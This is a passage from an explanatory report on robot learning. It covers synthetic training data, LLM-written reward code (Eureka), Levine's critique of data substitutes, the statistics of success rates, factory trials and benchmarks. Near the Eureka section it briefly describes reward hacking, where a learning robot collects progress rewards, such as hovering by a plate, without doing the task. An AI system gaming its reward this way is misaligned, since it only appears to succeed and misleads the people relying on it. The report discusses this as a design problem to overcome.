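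*Real2Render2Real* (2025) generates robot training data without simulating physics. A person scans the objects with a phone and films one demonstration, and the software renders thousands of variations with the robot arm in the picture. Policies trained this way matched policies trained on 150 teleoperated demonstrations. But without physics, the software can't check whether an object would have slipped out of the gripper.

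### Using generated video as data

NVIDIA's DreamGen (2025) produces robot demonstrations with a video generator instead of a simulator. The researchers first train the generator on recordings of their robot so it learns how the robot looks and moves. They then give it a picture of a scene and an instruction, and it generates a clip of the robot doing the task. An inverse-dynamics model estimates the action between each pair of frames, and an ordinary policy learns from the clips and estimated actions as if a person had recorded them.

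Some world action models use the same parts, but here the generator runs before training rather than while the robot is moving, so its slowness doesn't matter. NVIDIA's humanoid learned 22 new behaviours, such as pouring and hammering, although the teleoperated recordings covered only picking and placing in one room. In that room, success on new behaviours rose from about 11 to 43 per cent.

DreamGen's clips can contain the same kind of plausible error as DreamZero's predicted frames, and the policy then learns a grasp that will fail. MimicGen can reject a bad demonstration because its simulator shows whether the task succeeded, but DreamGen has no such check for its clips.

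### Labels, tasks and scenes from language models

Language models can't record movements, but they can supply much of the information that accompanies a recording, most simply a label. A policy that takes instructions can learn little from a recording of an arm moving a plate unless the recording has a description. Writing 36 million descriptions by hand for the clips in *Open-HumanWAM* would be impractical, so language models wrote most of them.

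To test how much such captions matter, Yuan and colleagues replaced each detailed description a vision-language model had written for their clips with a verb and a noun, such as "move plate". Predictions of wrist position got worse for both the VLA and the WAM, on real and simulated robots. Cutting long recordings into complete actions, each with a recognisable goal, also helped.

Language models can invent tasks too. In GenSim (2023), GPT-4 wrote the code for new simulated tabletop tasks, including the objects, the goal and a scripted way to produce demonstrations. GenSim added a task to a library if its code ran and the task could be solved, and GPT-4 used examples from the library to write more tasks. The library grew from ten human-written tasks to more than 100. Policies trained on the generated tasks did about 25 per cent better on new tasks with a real arm than policies that were not.

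RoboGen, from the same year, automated more of the process. A language model proposed a task for a given robot and object, listed the other objects the scene needed, and divided the task into steps. For each step it chose between motion planning and reinforcement learning, and wrote a reward if the step needed one. Given a microwave, it might propose heating a bowl of soup, add a bowl and a table to the scene, and have the robot learn to open the door first.

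Using language models to specify simulated scenes addresses the shortage of variety, since a model trained on text about kitchens can list thousands of things people do in them. It doesn't improve the simulator's physics, so if a language model specifies a scene with a wet sponge, the simulator still has to calculate how the sponge deforms.

### Eureka and rewards written as code

Language models can also write the rewards for reinforcement learning, which are hard to design well. A robot that is just starting to learn rarely finishes a task, so engineers add smaller rewards for progress. The robot often finds a way to collect these without doing the task.

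Eureka, which researchers at NVIDIA and several universities published in 2023, gave this job to GPT-4. The model received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, which told it which quantities a reward could use. For the plate, it might have written something like this:

```
near   = exp(-5 * distance(gripper, plate))
lifted = height(plate) > 0.05
placed = on(plate, stove)
reward = near + 2 * lifted + 10 * placed
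```

GPT-4 wrote 16 such programs at a time. The software trained a policy with each one and scored the policies using a separate measure of success that people had supplied. It then returned the best program to GPT-4, along with a summary of how each term had changed during training.

The summary makes the next attempt better than a guess. In the plate example, it might show `near` rising to 0.95 while `lifted` stayed at zero. The gripper would be hovering about a centimetre from the plate and earning almost the full reward for closeness. GPT-4 could respond by rewarding the robot for closing its fingers on the rim, or by reducing the reward for closeness. After five rounds, the software kept the best reward function it had found.

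Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat human-written ones on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. Trained on a series of progressively harder tasks, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. The human rewards were a strong baseline because the researchers who built the benchmark tasks had written them. But Eureka used 400 training runs per task, spread over five searches of five rounds each, and a fair comparison would give the researchers the same number.

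Later systems applied the method to real robots. DrEureka (2024) also had the language model choose how much to vary friction, weight and other properties in the simulator. A four-legged robot trained this way walked 34 per cent faster than one trained with human-designed settings, and another policy kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball. Text2Touch (2025) used the method on a real robot hand with touch sensors. The hand turned objects faster and more steadily when trained with the model's rewards than with a carefully tuned human reward, and the model's reward code was much shorter.

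Eureka's designers still chose the learning algorithm, built the simulator and decided when to stop. A coding agent could take over much of that work. Li and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2026 with a practice loop built around GPT-6 Astra, although the model revises its own notes and programs rather than training a policy.

Outside a simulator, more capable agents would still need a way to tell whether an attempt had worked, because reward code can't use a plate's height if no sensor measures it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, use human video to fill this gap. One model learns from the video to estimate how close a scene is to success, and another learns to predict the effect of an action. After a failure, the software proposes corrections, ranks them by their predicted results, and uses the best ones to train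 the policy. Average success on seven real-world tasks rose from 40 to 81 per cent without human help.

### Levine's objection

In July 2025, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence argued in an essay, "Sporks of AGI", that substitutes for robot data, such as simulation, human video and handheld grippers, limit what a policy can learn. Levine says each is meant to provide the benefits of large-scale robot data without the need to collect it, and he compares them to a spork, which is not much good as either a spoon or a fork.

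His argument starts with the conversion, in which somebody has to decide how the substitute corresponds to the robot. For instance, the gap between thumb and index finger might stand for the opening of a gripper. The policy can then learn only behaviour for which that correspondence holds. The 16 numbers can't represent a person steadying a plate with the little finger, for example.

Levine argues that bigger models should make it harder to transfer skills from human video to robots. A policy transfers what it learned from the video only if it treats the human hand and the robot's gripper as similar, and a more powerful model is better at telling them apart. Designers can hide the difference by covering the hands in the video or removing a camera, but this also removes information the robot could have used. He accepts substitutes as a supplement to robot data, much as a tennis player can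 learn something from watching matches.

*HumanScale* is evidence against the strongest form of this view, since human video produced lower errors on new tasks than robot data did. Levine can reply that all these models finished their training on robot demonstrations, so the video was a supplement. The robot data in the comparison was also narrow, and he considers narrow data a poor use of effort whatever its source. In a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, he says data is "more like an education program for your robot" than a commodity.

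*EgoStudy* provides mixed evidence on the claim about bigger models. Yuan and colleagues measured the distance between a model's internal features for human and robot images. In the VLA, the two sets of features moved closer together as the amount of human video grew, which is the opposite of what Levine's argument predicts. In the WAM, which has to generate the hands in its predicted frames, they did not. The dexterity results fit his argument better, because more video did not consistently help with the fingertips and wrist rotation, where human and robot bodies differ most.

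*Open-HumanWAM* also contains a case of the trade-off he describes. Most human video has no wrist-camera views. When Ma, Li and colleagues added these views during the robot training of their simpler design, success against new backgrounds fell from 46.1 per cent to between 33 and 34, even though the robot had more information. Their better design lost only 2.5 points, and a stage of training on human video with wrist cameras recovered most of that loss. At least some of these limits come from gaps in the recordings, and better recordings can remove them.

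By 2026 Levine was arguing mainly about the order of training. In the same interview, which 机器之心 published in Chinese, he says that a flight simulator helps a student pilot because the student already knows the real world, and that someone who has salted food can understand a cook reaching for the salt without analysing each muscle. He therefore expects a model with a solid base of robot experience to learn more from video and simulation, and thinks that starting with YouTube and adding robot data later may be the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues cite a study he co-wrote, which found that varied robot pretraining improves transfer from human video.

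*HumanScale* and the pure-video experiments in *Open-HumanWAM* train on human video before robot data, the order Levine advises against, and *EgoStudy* mixes the two throughout. None of them tries both orders. A direct test would train one model on human video and then robot data, and another on the same data in the opposite order, with the same short round of task demonstrations at the end. If Levine is right, the model trained on robot data first should do better on new tasks, and its lead should grow as the robot data becomes more varied.

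## How dependable are these robots in real work?

A factory that buys a robot needs to know how often someone will have to step in when it fails. Developers usually publish an average success rate instead, but even a high rate can mean frequent interventions when the robot makes hundreds of attempts in a working day.

### What an average leaves out

As in the earlier 20-step example, suppose one failed step ruins the whole job. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the robot finishes an *n*-step job with probability *p*ⁿ. At 96 per cent per step, it finishes a ten-step job 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it finishes a twenty-step job 82 per cent of the time.

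A robot that notices its mistakes does better. If it repairs a fraction *r* of them, it gets past each step with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If a robot gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.96 and repairs a failed step with probability *r* = 0.5, each step ends in success 98 per cent of the time, and the robot finishes a ten-step job 82 per cent of the time. With *r* = 0.9, it finishes 96 per cent of the time. Repairing half the mistakes raises the completion rate as much as avoiding half of them, but repairs take time, and some mistakes, such as smashing a plate, can't be repaired.

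A perfect score in a short test also proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is *f*, the robot gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

as the highest failure rate that a flawless run leaves plausible. After 100 trials with no failures, the robot might still fail 3 per cent of the time. Showing that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 flawless trials, far more than most laboratories run on a real robot.

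### Trials in factories

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. Google tested it on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the job was to pick loose metal brackets out of a bin and place them in the right containers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the work while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

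The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but this figure could refer to single brackets or to whole containers. If it refers to brackets, only about two-thirds of ten-bracket containers would be complete without repairs. If it refers to ten-bracket containers, the robot places each bracket correctly about 99.6 per cent of the time. The trial was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google did not disclose the trial's length, the number of attempts or the speed of the line.

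Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says the model improved a lot after a few weeks of extra training and got only slightly worse on the real line, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The small drop is encouraging because a factory has lighting, clutter and time pressure that a laboratory can avoid. But a robot that trains for a few weeks to do one sorting job is still far from one that can do whatever someone asks.

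The companies behind another factory trial published its length and speed. A wheeled humanoid from the British start-up Humanoid moved storage boxes at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, for more than eight hours. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports a speed of 60 moves an hour and a success rate above 90 per cent. That is about 480 moves, with up to 48 failures. If a worker had to fix each failure, 48 failures would require help every ten minutes on average, or every minute for a worker looking after ten such robots.

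Xiaomi reported on its own humanoid in July 2026, after a trial in its car factory. 辛 (2026), in *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law*, says the robot's success rate at assembly was close to a human worker's. When people rarely fail, a robot with a close success rate can still make many more mistakes than they do. If a worker fits 99.9 per cent of parts correctly and a robot fits 98 per cent, the robot makes twenty times as many mistakes.

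The companies involved supplied all of these figures. A factory manager would learn more from how many times per shift someone had to step in during paid work, but robot companies rarely publish that number. Ambi Robotics reports a similar figure for its package sorters, which drop a package a few times an hour, though the sorters rely partly on conventional engineering.

### GEN-1's unbroken runs

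Generalist AI gives more detail about its GEN-1 model, including how many times in a row the model did each of several tasks without anyone stepping in. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formulas above to those runs.

| Task | Run without intervention | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of such a run at 99 per cent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5 per cent | 42 per cent |
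| Packing phones | 100 | 3 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17 per cent | 1 in 70 million |

The run with the blocks is strong evidence that GEN-1 succeeds at that task well over 99 per cent of the time. The T-shirt run is much weaker evidence, because a robot that failed 3 per cent of the time would still get 86 in a row right about once in 14 tries.

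These limits hold only if the company decided in advance which runs to count. If it filmed many runs and published only the longest, the true failure rates could be higher. A run without intervention may also include failures, because nobody has to stop the robot when it folds a shirt badly.

Generalist AI's headline average of 99 per cent appears to cover three tasks: folding boxes, packing phones and servicing vacuums. The company's previous model scored 81, 62 and 50 per cent on them, which average to the 64 per cent it gives for comparison. Without pretraining, the scores were 13, 42 and 2 per cent.

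GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, counting only the folding. At that pace, a robot with a steady supply of cardboard would fold about 300 boxes an hour, and a 1 per cent failure rate would mean three failures an hour. A faster robot therefore needs a higher success rate, or people will have to step in more often.

Generalist AI acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach a 99 per cent success rate on every task the company has tried, and that some jobs require a higher rate. It also warns that the model's improvisation can be a liability. For example, GEN-1 sometimes shakes a bag to settle an object inside, which a customer packing fragile goods might not want.

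### Learning from practice

A policy that only imitates people tends to be no faster than they were, and it gets little training on the mistakes it makes itself. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to let a VLA practise on real robots. Each round of practice has four stages:

1. The robots attempt the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
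2. The team trains a value function on the recordings. From the camera images, it predicts the number of steps left before the task is finished, and it treats a failed attempt as a very long one.
3. Software uses these predictions to score each stretch of movement. If the value function predicts *m* steps left before the stretch and *m*′ after it, and the stretch took *N* steps, its "advantage" is *A* = *m* − *m*′ − *N*.
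4. The team trains the VLA on all the recordings, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" attached to each movement according to its score. When the robot is working, the prompt always contains the positive label.

Suppose the value function predicts 200 steps left as the gripper approaches a plate. Fifty steps later, the robot has a firm grip and the prediction is 120. The advantage is 200 − 120 − 50 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the plate had slipped and the prediction had risen to 260, the advantage would have been −110. The labels work like the quality labels in the later π0.7. Human corrections always get the positive label.

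The team tested the method on making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and difficult laundry items the robot completed per hour, and roughly halved its failures on them. By the end, the robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on everything except the difficult laundry, for which the test item was a button-up shirt. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

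An attempt counted as a failure if it ran over a time limit, which was 200 seconds for an espresso and ten minutes for a box. Most of the failures with boxes were attempts that ran over time. A factory could make up for a slow robot by adding another, but it would have to throw crushed boxes away, so the success rate may understate how useful the robot was.

However, practice took a lot of work. For the boxes, the robots made 600 attempts on their own and 360 with human help in each of two rounds. Output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. People still had to judge every attempt and reset the scene. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind says that robots in general learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

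Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent means halving the failures just over three times. The box and T-shirt experiments stopped after two rounds, so they don't show whether further rounds would keep halving failures or bring smaller gains.

### Tests that outsiders run

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same model of robot arm. They invented their own tasks and arranged their own scenes. For each task, they ran two policies one after the other from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which was which. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and recorded which one they preferred.

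To turn the preferences into a ranking, the simplest method gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that policy A beats policy B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

Chess ratings work in a similar way. Two equal policies each win half the time, and a policy whose ability score is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73 per cent of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of each task, because a comparison reveals little when the task is trivial or impossible for both policies.

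The researchers checked the ranking by having every policy attempt every task, which took 4,284 trials. A conventional test, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, matched the full results less closely than the blind comparisons did. Even an honest in-house test can therefore rank policies badly if it covers too few situations.

The evaluators also recorded differences that a success rate would not show. In one comparison, both policies nearly closed a drawer, but one went straight to it while the other was diverted by plastic food on the way. In 11 per cent of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores.

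The policies coped well with changes in lighting, background and camera position. They were fairly good at picking, placing and pushing objects, but had trouble with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps. All seven policies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

RoboChallenge, another shared test, lets developers run their policies remotely on robots that its organisers maintain. Its tasks are fixed, so it is easier to repeat than RoboArena but also easier to prepare for.

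Shared tests usually produce much lower scores than companies' own trials. In Xiaomi's tests, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 75 per cent of the time on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms. 辛 reports that it averaged 13.93 per cent on the RoboDojo benchmark in July 2026. That score ranked first, ahead of the previous best of 8.80 per cent.

This gap mostly reflects how much these models depend on preparation for a task, and it doesn't mean that Xiaomi's own figure is wrong. Xiaomi's trials covered four kinds of tidying, on robots it had trained the model to use, while RoboDojo's simulated tasks include many that are deliberately difficult and some that come with no demonstrations. GEN-1 and Apollo 2 were also trained for the particular jobs in their tests.

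The most useful figure depends on the buyer. A carmaker that wants a robot to sort the same brackets for years can spend weeks preparing it, so the best guide is a success rate from the carmaker's own line, provided the trial is long enough. The shared tests are more useful to someone who wants a robot to tidy whatever children leave on the floor. An average can mislead either buyer if it covers very different skills, as it did in Embo's results.

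### Why the robots fail

Better language models should help robots understand instructions, and better vision-language models should help them judge scenes correctly. Neither will help much if the fingers slip or a motor overheats, as happened in some of GPT-6 Astra's trials on real robots.

In Google's results from July 2026, a robot succeeded 92 per cent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent of the time at screwing one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The robot used the same five-fingered hand for both tasks, and the two instructions are about equally easy to understand. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* attributes the difference to the movement, because screwing a bulb in requires the hand to keep it aligned while turning it. Most of the failures at screwing the bulb in were therefore probably due to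 difficulty controlling contact with the bulb, rather than misunderstanding the instruction.

The hand may be part of the problem. The same model succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time at precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper, but 40 per cent of the time at handling a ziplock bag with the five-fingered hand. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but Google also describes manipulation with many fingers as a remaining challenge. Better hands might help, though more joints also give the policy more to control.

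Some failures in RoboArena involved understanding, such as picking the wrong object or ignoring part of an instruction. All seven policies started from the vision-language model PaliGemma or from π0, which is built on it, but those that predicted actions as FAST tokens followed instructions more precisely than those that used flow matching. Some of these mistakes must therefore come from how developers train the policy, and a better language model alone might not fix them.

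Practice can also correct a recurring mistake without any change to the language model. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led their robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time.

General-purpose models may do more for reliability by detecting failures. If a robot that succeeds in screwing in a bulb on 36 per cent of tries could detect each failure and start again, it would have a 1 − 0.64³ ≈ 74 per cent chance of succeeding within three tries. This assumes that a failed try does no damage and that the robot doesn't keep failing for the same reason.

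Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can check a robot's work on video, identifies key moments with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. With that error, it can spot a bracket on the floor and have the robot pick it up, but it is too slow to save a slipping plate.

A model can also help between attempts, when speed matters less. According to 凤凰网, Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon analyzed videos of failed attempts during the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5, suggested causes, and then tested possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. A language model used this way could help even with failures caused by contact, because it would improve the policy's training rather than control the fingers itself.
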